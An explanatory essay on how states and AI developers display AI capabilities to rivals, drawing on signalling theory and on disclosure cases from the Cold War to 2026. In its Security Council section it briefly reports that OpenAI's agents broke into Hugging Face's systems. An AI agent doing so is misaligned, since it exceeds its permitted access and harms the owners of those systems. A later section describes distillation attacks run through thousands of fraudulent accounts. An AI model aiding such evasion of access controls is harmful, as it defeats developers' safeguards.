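# Showing AI capabilities to rival states: signalling, verification and misperception

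## What counts as displaying an AI capability to a rival state

Governments and companies often let foreign rivals see what their artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or tell them about it. They do so at parades and arms fairs, on television, through published test scores and product launches, and in briefings to diplomats. Some want to deter an enemy, others to win a contract or calm an ally. Displaying capabilities to rivals is much older than AI, and most of the theory about it grew out of the Cold War and its nuclear weapons. That theory fits AI awkwardly because outsiders can see little of what makes an AI system good or bad.

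One example is a Chinese television report from 20 January 2026, in which the state broadcaster CCTV gave details of a drone-swarm test by the National University of Defence Technology, an institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) (Morris, Gao and Cheng, *PLA Watch*, 2026). According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, the central claim is that one soldier can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles.

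From this broadcast, a foreign analyst learns the names of a university working on the problem and of a researcher there, who explains the work. The analyst also learns that the PLA was willing to show both on television. The PLA's idea is that some drones in a swarm scout, some act as decoys and some attack, and the group is supposed to keep working under jamming. The broadcast also suggests that someone considered a ratio of one operator to 200 drones impressive enough to publicize.

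Neither Rediff nor Morris and colleagues report whether 200 drones ever flew together, how many attempts the team made, how many drones crashed, what the soldier had to do, or whether any combat unit owns the system. Press accounts also differ on what the film showed. Rediff describes footage of researchers watching the status of multiple drones on a screen, and the figure of 200 comes from CCTV's report. The trade site DroneXL (2026) describes footage of a single operator directing 200 drones, and concludes that China "just demonstrated mass coordination" on a scale that American systems have not publicly matched. A claim about what one soldier can do may have been reported as a filmed demonstration.

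### Five terms and three claims

A *display* is any act by which a state or developer lets a foreign audience see what an AI system can do, or hear claims about it. The CCTV report is a display whether or not 200 drones took off. A *demonstration* is a display in which the audience sees the system perform a task, live, on film or in a published test. *Deployed capability* is what a system does reliably when ordinary users operate it, in the conditions and numbers in which its owner fields it. A prototype flown by its own university team on a day the team chose is far from deployed capability.

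A *signal* is an act meant to change what an observer believes about the sender. A *misperception* is a false belief about a rival's capability or intent, whether or not anyone meant to cause it. An American planner who believes the PLA has a working 200-drone swarm when it does not has misperceived, as has one who dismisses a real swarm as propaganda. Snyder writes in *Robert Jervis*, summarising Jervis's work on misperception, that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see.

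A state may use a display to convey any of three claims: that it has a capability, that it has fielded the capability in quantity, or that it would use it. Each claim needs different evidence, and Morris and colleagues describe some of each from the same few weeks. The swarm film is evidence about whether the capability exists. On fielding, they put more weight on the PLA's decision to write drone warfare into its annual training requirements instead of leaving it to one-off exercises, though this does not show how many drones it has. On willingness, or *resolve*, they report that a PLA reconnaissance drone briefly entered the airspace of the Pratas Islands, according to Taiwan's defence ministry. The PLA described the flight as routine training. The flight did not require AI, but it is better evidence than a film of a test range of how much risk Beijing will run.

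### Channels

A rival state can learn about the same AI capability in several ways. Each way has at least one example with a known date, though some of the examples are not purely AI systems.

- Parade: in September 2025 the Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon for disabling drones, appeared in the military parade in Beijing.
- Arms fair: the Swarm-2, a launch vehicle said to carry 48 drones, made its first appearance at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*.
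- Filmed trial: CCTV's swarm report of January 2026.
- Combat use: Israel reportedly flew an AI-guided drone swarm over Gaza in May 2021.
- Benchmark score, meaning a result on a standard test: in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published scores that put its R1 model about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics.
- Model release: OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, each released new models in the week before they addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted.
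- Private briefing: these leave few public traces, but a White House dinner on 24 September 2026, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), at least gave American technology executives the chance to talk to Xi Jinping directly.

The same system can appear in more than one channel. CCTV filmed the Swarm-2 in operation after it appeared at the air show, so an analyst who treats the show and the film as independent evidence is counting one programme twice.

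### Several audiences at once

Very few displays are meant for the rival alone. Allies, voters, investors and export customers also watch, and sometimes the rival is only a minor audience. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) argues that a small Chinese company advertising drone swarms is probably seeking PLA contracts. Because the advertising is public, the US government can see it too.

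A buyer wants to know what will be delivered, an investor wants to know what the firm might sell in a few years, and a rival state wants to know what could be used against it next month. An honest statement to investors can therefore lead a rival to badly overestimate the immediate danger.

In a 2026 state television film, for example, engineers at the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned arms maker, claimed that their drones could "operate entirely on their own without human controls", the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports. This is a selling point for a procurement officer who worries about jamming, but a foreign defence ministry may take it to mean that China is ready to let machines attack with nobody in charge. *Çin'den otonom dron sürüsü gösterisi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, reports a similar claim from the 200-drone film, that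 the swarm keeps cooperating after it loses its command link, alongside experts' fears of weapons that escape control or pick the wrong targets. Yet China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in September 2026 that humans must always keep the final decision over military AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). The two statements could both be true if a commander approves the target before the link drops, but a foreign listener can't tell from the engineers' claim whether that happens.

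American displays also have the problem of reaching several audiences at once. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and "we're going to keep it that way", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). This can reassure voters or shareholders, but it sounds like a statement of policy in Beijing. Export customers are another audience. Morris and colleagues note that American operations in Venezuela appeared to defeat the country's Russian air defences and Chinese radars, which may have made both suppliers think about how well their exports work. If a Chinese firm then shows off new equipment to reassure its buyers, the United States and Taiwan will see it too.

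An analyst can also make the opposite error, dismissing a true claim after deciding it was meant only for investors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute treats the CETC claims as somewhat more credible because China's civilian drone sector has made similar ones. That is reasonable if the claims are independent, but much less so if the firms are pursuing the same customer and have all learned which claims appeal to it.

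### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, AI companies addressed rival governments directly at the UN Security Council. France, which held the presidency, had convened what Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At a debate a year earlier, described in CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, the briefers were the Secretary-General and two scientists. In 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in the chamber, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, appeared by video. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei cited a discovery announced by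 Anthropic that might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The reports mention no model performing a task in front of the Council, so the companies displayed capability through claims. Their warnings count as such claims, because a developer who fears losing control of its product also implies that the product is powerful.

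Delangue's contribution was odder because he, the head of an American company, vouched for a Chinese product in front of both governments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and he told the Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted.

A rival delegation would have heard nearly opposite messages about American intentions from the companies and the government. Altman and Amodei promised to slow down when safety required it, but they could bind only their companies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who could speak for the state, called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence" and said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. Russia's deputy representative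 wanted such dialogue to be between governments, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. That position is self-interested, but it points to a real difficulty in knowing whose statements a rival should rely on.

### Why a missile is easier to show

In an interview for *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021), the security scholar Joe Burton said that "deterrence was effective because we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like." Very little of an AI capability is visible. When a state tests a missile, a rival can measure the trajectory with its own radars and satellites. Those sensors can also count the drones in a swarm and time their movements, but they can't observe the software that coordinates the drones, which is the important part. From a distance, drones following routes loaded before take-off can look much like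 drones that assign tasks among themselves in flight. This is probably a large part of why experts told Euronews for *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, even though the country has displayed autonomous drones and robot dogs.

A model's test results can also change greatly with the software around it (its *harness*) and the effort testers put into getting the best out of it. Developers then add *safeguards*, the refusals and access limits that make the public version do less than the underlying model can. In Delangue's story, for example, his engineers cared in July about how much a model would do for them without refusing. The question "how good is this system?" therefore has several correct answers, and a display usually gives one of them.

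An assessment of an AI capability quickly becomes outdated. An air force can plan against the same type of missile for decades, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months, and an accurate assessment of the old model is then misleading.

Finally, private firms hold most of the leading systems. A general staff decides when to roll out its missiles, but not when OpenAI launches a product. Trump's boast about leading China rests on systems that his government mostly does not own. *ورود هوش مصنوعی به دستور کار شورای امنیت سازمان ملل* (2026), a report by the Iranian agency Mehr News, concluded from the Security Council briefing that a company that sets a model's safety limits, access and release date decides part of the distribution of technological power.

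Wilner and colleagues add that some uses of AI deter no particular actor because nobody knows about them. Border agencies do not publish how they detect smugglers, so a smuggler who gets caught cannot tell whether the cause was AI, good intelligence or bad luck. Their interviews took place before the public had chatbots, however, and a rival can now test a released model for weeks, which it cannot do with most missiles.

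### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, from *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), helps sort this evidence. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Jervis uses "signals" in a narrower sense than usual, for statements or actions whose meaning rests on a "tacit or explicit understanding among the actors". A liar can send the same signal as easily as an honest person. Indices are statements or actions that "carry some inherent evidence that the image projected is correct", because observers believe they are inextricably linked to the sender's capabilities or intentions.

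Snyder describes indices as things too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake, and he connects signals and indices to what later scholars called cheap talk and costly signals. His description is a stronger claim than Jervis's definition, which only requires observers to *believe* that an index is linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions. The difference matters when judging a display, because a sender who knows what its rival treats as an index has a strong incentive to fake one. Snyder himself credits Jervis with studying how states manipulate indices.

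CCTV's figure of 200 drones is a signal in Jervis's sense. A radar track of 200 drones over a Chinese test range, recorded by someone else, would be an index of the number, but not of who or what was steering them. The footage falls between the two, because viewers treat video as evidence but the broadcaster chooses what to film and what to cut. For software, a developer's announced score is a signal. An *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it, is an index that a rival can examine on its own computers. It shows only the least that the developer can do, because the developer may have a better model that it has not released.

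## Deciding what to show and what to keep secret

A developer that keeps its best model unreleased can't impress a rival with it. Governments have long had the same problem with secret weapons, because a weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning one that a government keeps secret. But once a rival knows about a weapon, the weapon may not work for long.

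Some capabilities lose more value than others when they are revealed. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a *clandestine capability* loses much of its military value once the rival knows enough to counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If the North Koreans understood which flaws these methods exploit, they could fix them. Washington could claim, without explaining how, that it can disable the missiles, but Pyongyang would probably think it was bluffing. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also help the North Koreans find the flaws.

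In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, described the Pentagon's policy this way: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

### Green and Long's two variables

In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they have, or could get, another way of doing the same job, and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. The rival might also copy the capability, which is a separate danger and a serious one for AI.

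Long explained on a podcast from the journal International Security (2021) that the best capability to reveal is one of many the state has and targets a weakness the rival would need years to repair. A state should hide a unique capability if the rival could easily fix the weakness it exploits. Other combinations are harder to judge because the choice depends on an estimate of how long the repair would take.

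Washington made opposite choices, two decades apart, about whether to reveal how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at finding them. According to Long, American officials thought this gave them warning of a major war that they could hardly get otherwise. They also thought the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily, for instance by building quieter submarines, so they kept the capability secret. The Soviets found out anyway from their spies in the US Navy, John Walker and his accomplices. They built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines closer to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to regain part of what it had lost.

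By the 1980s American officials had become confident that the Soviets would have real trouble building quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about how the Americans found them. US admirals began to talk about tracking Soviet submarines in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning American military and industrial strength, and persuade them that it was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective. That is hard to test, because the Soviet Union had severe economic problems at the time, which could also have discouraged it from competing.

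If East German intelligence sources are right, CANOPY WING was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long consider concealment the obvious choice, since the programme could have been extremely valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily if they had learned of them. The Soviets may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s, in which case even this secret didn't last long.

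Washington made the opposite choice in 1983, after the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, and lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that they had lied. The release revealed to Moscow that the Americans were listening to low-level voice traffic. But the United States had other sources, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. Green and Long add that the Soviet Air Defence Forces were powerful, slow-moving and likely to resist a major overhaul.

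Green and Long are partly guessing at the motives in this case, and the CANOPY WING evidence is second-hand. All the cases come from one rivalry. At most, I expect them to help a planner ask the right questions.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state can also reveal part of a capability. Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, reviews Green and Long's theory in *Article Review 145* and objects that they use "capability" to mean hardware, while the Pentagon defines it as the ability to complete a task. By the Pentagon's definition, a navy can convince a rival that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked but fed them false information about how.

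Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, recommended the same approach for AI in an interview with Wilner and colleagues. He advised letting others know that the systems exist while hiding the technology. An AI developer could do this by publishing what a model achieved but not how it was trained. The approach works less well when the result reveals the secret, as when an AI system breaks into a rival's network and so shows the rival the location of at least one vulnerability.

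Hiding everything also has military drawbacks. Holmes points out that a weapon may perform badly if nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions. Mahnken's example is the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French developed so secretly in the 1860s that the army had little chance to work out how to use it, and it made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long describe a modern version of the problem in American war games, where participants are told only that some secret capability exists and will work. One organiser called this "magic pixie dust". Such secrecy would probably do more harm with an AI system that changes every few months than with a gun, because users have to keep relearning what the system can do.

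### Mahnken's three models and five criteria

Thomas Mahnken wrote *Selective Disclosure* as president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. It distinguishes three kinds of weapons programme by when and why the rival learns about them.

In a *standard programme*, the government announces the weapon when work on it begins. The rival can follow its cost, schedule and approximate performance for years, but may not learn enough to build a counter until after the weapon is in service. The American B-1 bomber was one example. Its planners had good reason to expect that an openly announced low-flying bomber would make the Soviets spend even more on air defence.

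In a *classified programme*, the government hides the weapon, or its key features, to delay the rival's response. The secrecy can last more than a decade. Tacit Blue, an experimental stealth aircraft, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, but the US government did not acknowledge it until 1996.

*Selective disclosure* means revealing chosen facts about a capability to produce a particular reaction. A state may show a weapon before it can field it, or one it will never field. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Both systems were expensive and poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States deployed. A state can also show a system that is about to become obsolete, hoping its rival will spend money countering it.

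A commercial AI model doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Its developer typically trains it in private, then announces it and releases it to customers within days. A rival gets less warning than it had with the B-1, but much better access afterwards.

Mahnken gives five criteria for deciding whether to reveal something:

- How much the rival thinks the capability matters. It should be something that would change the military balance in the rival's eyes.
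- How the rival's bureaucracy will react. Officials there will argue about what the revelation means, and they have budgets and favourite projects to defend.
- How fast the rival can counter it. Governments have guarded code-breaking and electronic warfare especially closely because a rival can counter them quickly.
- How much effort the counter would take. If it is cheap, the state should protect the capability; if it is very expensive, revealing the capability could drain the rival's resources.
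- How quickly the revealing state can take its own next step. A state with several follow-on systems ready can afford to lose the advantage of the first.

The third and fourth criteria split what Green and Long treat as one variable. The two can differ, since a rich state might counter something quickly but at enormous cost. The fifth is the most favourable to AI developers, who may already be testing a successor when they release a model.

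Planners should be careful about using displays of capability to make a rival spend money. Mahnken warns that this approach worked against a Soviet Union whose economy was a fraction of the size of America's, so Washington could spend more than it made Moscow spend in some areas and still come out ahead. He doubts that it would work against China. A display that provokes China into investing heavily in AI could leave the United States facing a stronger competitor.

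### Revealing a capability in a crisis

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a confrontation. It uses a formal model, a mathematical description of how states bargain, in which an aggressor and a defender are in a dispute where each side's gain is the other's loss. War would be costly, so both would prefer to get what they can without fighting, but neither knows exactly how strong the other is. Revealing a new weapon changes the rival's estimate of how a war would go, and therefore what it is willing to risk. The report identifies three situations in which revealing one is rational.

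A state may reveal a capability instead of applying direct military pressure. This works when the state is much stronger than its rival and the rival doesn't realise it. The rival also has to notice the display and draw the right conclusion, so the paper recommends combining it with diplomacy and deliberate messages. In the paper's example, China shows a new weapon during a standoff with the Philippines instead of sending more ships.

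When the two sides are about equally strong, a state may reveal a capability to *reduce risk* from a rival that is gambling. The argument draws on prospect theory, which holds that people who think they are losing will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. If China's leaders blockaded Taiwan in this frame of mind, the United States could show a weapon they had not counted on and give them a reason to reconsider.

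The third reason is to *compensate* for setbacks elsewhere. States judge each other by how their forces perform in other wars. Russia's poor performance in Ukraine lowered NATO's estimate of its strength, so the authors expect Moscow to show off more new weapons than Washington in the coming years. The same reasoning can favour secrecy. If Beijing concludes from wars in Ukraine and the Middle East that American equipment is weak, it has less need to show its own.

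The argument about risk seems to me the weakest of these. The authors suggest that a Chinese gamble over Taiwan might have more to do with palace politics and economic decline than with military judgement. If so, better information about American weapons might not change the decision. Mahnken similarly writes that revealing a capability in a crisis is unlikely to override the political pressures behind the conflict.

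Long raises a different objection. Even if the display works and the rival backs down, the rival can repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and come back in two years, unless the state uses the moment to settle the dispute. Jensen and colleagues say that a display gives states time to find a way out. Long might agree, but he thinks it often achieves nothing more. Whether the extra time is worth revealing a secret weapon depends on what diplomats can do with it.

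A crisis also leaves the rival only days or weeks to reassess the balance of power, which is especially hard with AI because so little of a state's AI capability is visible.

### A worked example

A state can decide whether to reveal a capability by comparing the political gain with the expected military loss. Let *d* be the political gain, *w* the wartime value the state would lose if the rival countered the capability, and *r* the chance that the rival finds an effective counter before the state uses it. The expected loss is *r* × *w*, so the state should reveal the capability when *d* > *r* × *w*.

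| Situation | *d* | *w* | *r* | *r* × *w* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is slow to respond | 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Reveal |
| Rival responds well | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | Conceal |
| Rival responds well, but the state has a substitute | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Reveal |

Both of Green and Long's variables affect this calculation. The rival's ability to respond determines *r*, and a substitute lowers *w* because the state loses less when the rival counters the original. With *d* at 3 and *w* at 10, the choice changes when *r* passes 0.3. An analyst who can only say that *r* is between 0.2 and 0.6 can't choose yet, and should find out more about the rival before working on the other two numbers.

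The simple version assumes that a hidden capability stays hidden, but the Walker case shows that it may not. Suppose there is already a 0.4 chance that the rival will discover and counter the capability anyway, and that revealing it raises the chance to 0.6. Revealing adds only 0.2 to the risk, an expected loss of 2 when *w* is 10. Revealing is now the better choice, although in the table concealing was better at 0.6. People who guard secrets for a living may tend to forget this, because they compare the risk of revealing with a perfect secret.

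The gain *d* also depends on whether the rival believes the display. If the rival doesn't, the state may give away a useful clue without gaining any deterrence.

### Unpatched flaws and drone swarms

The first example is a cyber capability that relies on unpatched flaws. Long uses software as his example of an easy repair, because the rival may only have to change a few lines of code and distribute an update. If *r* is 0.9 and *w* is 10, the political gain would have to be greater than 9 to justify revealing the capability, so the state should normally keep the flaws secret.

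A state can give away some software flaws if it has an AI system that keeps finding new ones to replace them. It could, for instance, report a few serious flaws to the companies that make the software and publicise the discovery after they have fixed them. A rival would learn that the system works without learning which flaws the state is keeping secret. But the rival might still get a similar system and search its own software first, which would counter many of the state's secret flaws at once.

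If a drone swarm needs a radio link to coordinate, the state most needs to hide the details of that link. A rival that knows the frequencies and how the drones react when they lose contact can design a jammer and practise with it. The size of the swarm is much safer to reveal. The figure of 200 drones in CCTV's report would probably help a rival very little in building a jammer.

How the state shows the swarm therefore matters. A film need not reveal the radio signals, but the rival can record them during a live flight near a border. The live flight is better evidence for the rival but more dangerous for the owner. If the swarm keeps working under jamming, as the Chinese developers intend, *r* is low and a live flight carries little risk. If it doesn't, they have good reason to show it only on television.

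*w* depends on what other weapons the state could use. An army with plenty of missiles and ordinary drones loses less when someone learns to jam its swarm than an army that has built its plans around the swarm, so showing the same film would be a large risk only for the second army.

### Copying a general model

A general model, such as the ones behind commercial chatbots, can write software, analyse documents and help with planning. A rival can't counter all of these uses with one measure, such as repairing a single flaw. The calculation above therefore gives a low *r* and implies that the developer's government should be willing to show the model, but it leaves out copying. If a rival builds an equally good model, the state loses its lead even though the rival has not countered the original.

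If *c* is the harm to the state from helping the rival catch up by copying, the state should reveal when *d* > *r* × *w* + *c*. Suppose *d* is 3, *w* is 10 and *r* is 0.1. Without copying, the state should reveal, since 3 is more than 1. If *c* is 4, it should conceal, since 3 is less than 5. These numbers are again invented, and *c* is probably the hardest to estimate.

*Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog's exchange with Green and Long, dealt with the risk that clandestine technology spreads. One could defend the two-variable theory by treating copying as another way for the rival to respond. I think copying should be kept separate from defence, since a country that is very bad at defending itself against AI could still be very good at building it.

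A display helps rivals copy a capability partly by showing that it can be achieved. Research groups spend a lot of effort on approaches that may never work, and a rival that has seen a result knows that at least one approach does. It can then move money and people to the problem with more confidence, even if the developer has published nothing about its methods. The developer can prevent this only by hiding the result itself, which means giving up the display.

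The second way is public access. A rival can put many questions to a model and use the answers to train its own, a technique called *distillation*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns by Chinese companies the same month.

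These are accusations by companies against their competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, placed them in a long argument about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to who used the method here and how they got access. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the Chinese models improved, because 16 million carefully chosen answers could improve a model far more than 16 million ordinary ones.

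There is better evidence on how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined index of capabilities was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The change is too small to show that closed developers are pulling away.

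The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so these figures suggest how long a rival would have to wait for a similar capability even if it did no research of its own. A rival with good private models could be closer behind. We can't tell from the figures how much of the catching up was due to displays or distillation, since developers elsewhere would have made some of the same discoveries anyway. The figures also leave out unreleased models, so a developer's real lead may be longer.

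A lead of four to seven months reduces the value of both hiding a general model and showing it. Hiding it is less useful because its military advantage may be gone before a war starts. Showing it is less useful because Long's main argument for revealing capabilities in peacetime is that the state can lock in political gains, and few diplomatic negotiations finish in four months. The state might do better to advertise something that lasts longer, such as its ability to keep producing leading models. This is close to what the Americans did when they showed the Soviets "the mountain".

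### When the system belongs to a company

These judgements are difficult even inside a government. Mahnken says that acquisition officials want to show that their programmes work to keep their funding, while security officials want to keep the programmes secret. The soldiers who will use a weapon need enough openness to train with it, but also want it to surprise the enemy. He concludes that only someone as senior as the defence secretary can weigh these competing interests. Green and Long worry that such people are too busy, and that very few others have access to all the secret programmes. They propose a single committee for the whole government, with its own full-time staff.

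No such committee decides when an American company releases a chatbot. To make sales, the company has to tell customers what its model can do and let them use it. It also needs to persuade investors and attract researchers. All of this increases *d* for the company. If the release helps a foreign army, however, the company bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose a release is worth 3 to the company, but its country loses 5 in military advantage. The company has good commercial reasons to go ahead, and may not know about the loss, because the government's estimate of it is secret.

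Ernest Herold, who has worked for both NATO and IBM, said on the International Security podcast that firms selling to governments are generally very careful with secrets because they want to keep their customers. He added that technology companies come from a culture of open standards but learn quickly when they start working with defence ministries. But a developer with millions of other users depends less on the government's business, so it has less to lose by disappointing it. Herold also mentioned Silicon Valley companies that have refused to work with the government because they disagreed with its purposes.

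A company may limit the damage for its own reasons, since it, like the government, doesn't want competitors to distil its model. It can block suspicious accounts or offer its strongest version only to customers it has checked. IAPS argues for targeted government intervention because the industry's own defences leave significant gaps. Such measures reduce copying through access to the model, but the company still shows everyone that the model's capabilities are possible when it announces them.

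A defence ministry therefore controls only part of the capability. It usually can't decide whether a rival learns how good the commercial model is, and should assume that the rival will test it. It can still hide which tasks it uses the model for, what secret data it has added and how well its staff work with it, none of which a rival can download.

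## Making a display believable to a sceptical rival

A state that reveals a capability gains little if its rival thinks it is bluffing. The rival has good reason to be suspicious, because a state without the capability would also like to look strong. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces the best-known solution, the *costly signal*, to the economist Michael Spence. In the 1970s, Spence wrote about sellers who try to convince buyers that their products are good by doing something that would cost more if the products were bad. A costly signal is one that a sender without the claimed capability or intent would find too expensive or too risky to send.

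### The separation condition

A display is informative when only a state that has the capability would gain more than it loses by making the display.

Suppose two states each claim to have a drone swarm that works under jamming, but only one is telling the truth. Convincing the rival is worth 10 to either state. This number and the probabilities later in this section are illustrative.

| Display | Cost with a working swarm | Cost without one | Who would do it |
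|---|---|---|---|
| Edited film | 1 | 3 | Both |
| Parade of new launch trucks | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Trial under jamming chosen by foreign observers | 4 | 20 | Only the state with a working swarm |

The cost of 20 covers the work of rigging a test that someone else designed and the risk that the observers will notice. The parade costs an honest state twice as much as the trial, but the rival learns nothing from it about whether the swarm works, because a bluffing state can afford the same parade.

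The value of convincing the rival matters too. If it is 25, perhaps because success would prevent an invasion, the bluffing state has a reason to rig the trial as well. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found a similar problem with promises about very powerful AI. A country that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from reassuring them than a peaceful country would, so it would make any fixed sacrifice that the peaceful country was willing to make.

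### The likelihood-ratio rule

Few real displays separate honest states from bluffing ones perfectly. A state with a working swarm may refuse a trial to protect its secrets, and a state with a bad swarm may get lucky. An observer can handle such partial evidence with a rule from probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds that the claim is true before seeing the display, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the display is if the claim is true than if it is false. When an honest state and a bluffing state are equally likely to put on the display, the ratio is 1 and the observer's odds shouldn't change.

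Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has a usable drone swarm. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rival then broadcasts a film of its drones. The analyst thinks such a film is 90% likely if the rival has a usable swarm and 60% likely if it doesn't, since films are easy to make and a prototype can provide the pictures. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to about 0.64, a probability of about 39%.

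Suppose the rival instead holds a successful trial under jamming chosen by foreign observers. The analyst puts the chance of this at 60% if the swarm is usable and 5% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 12, which raises the odds to about 5.1 to 1 and the probability to about 84%.

A state with a usable swarm is more likely to release a film of it than to hold a successful trial, yet the film is much weaker evidence, because an incapable state could produce a film more easily than a successful trial. Analysts need to ask both how likely a capable state is to make a given display and how likely an incapable state is to do the same.

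The absence of a film is also evidence. On the same figures, a state with a usable swarm has a 10% chance of releasing no film and a state without one has a 40% chance, so a rival that sees no film should lower its estimate that the state has a usable swarm from 30% to about 10%. This is reasonable only for a state that habitually shows off its weapons. For a state that hides its best systems, the 10% is far too low, and the absence of a film is much weaker evidence.

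The rule also explains why a good display can fail to convince. An analyst who started at 5% instead of 30% would reach only 39% after the same jamming trial. Both analysts have reasoned correctly, so a sender needs to know what the rival believed beforehand.

### CSET's four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. Quek classified signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

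| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | Mainly evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test and evaluate models | Intent |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investment in testing facilities | Intent, and some capability to test |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | Intent, and the computing power available |
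| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models | Intent, and capability if outsiders can examine the models |

The last column doesn't come from CSET's brief, which is about intentions. Most of the brief's examples are only indirect evidence of what an AI system can do. Chip accounting is probably the most useful of them for judging capability, because a developer needs enough chips to train or run a large model, but it doesn't show how well the developer uses those chips.

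CSET's general definition of a costly signal can mislead here because it describes a penalty that the sender incurs if it backs down or fails to keep a promise. That fits tying hands, but a sender incurs sunk and instalment costs even if it keeps every promise.

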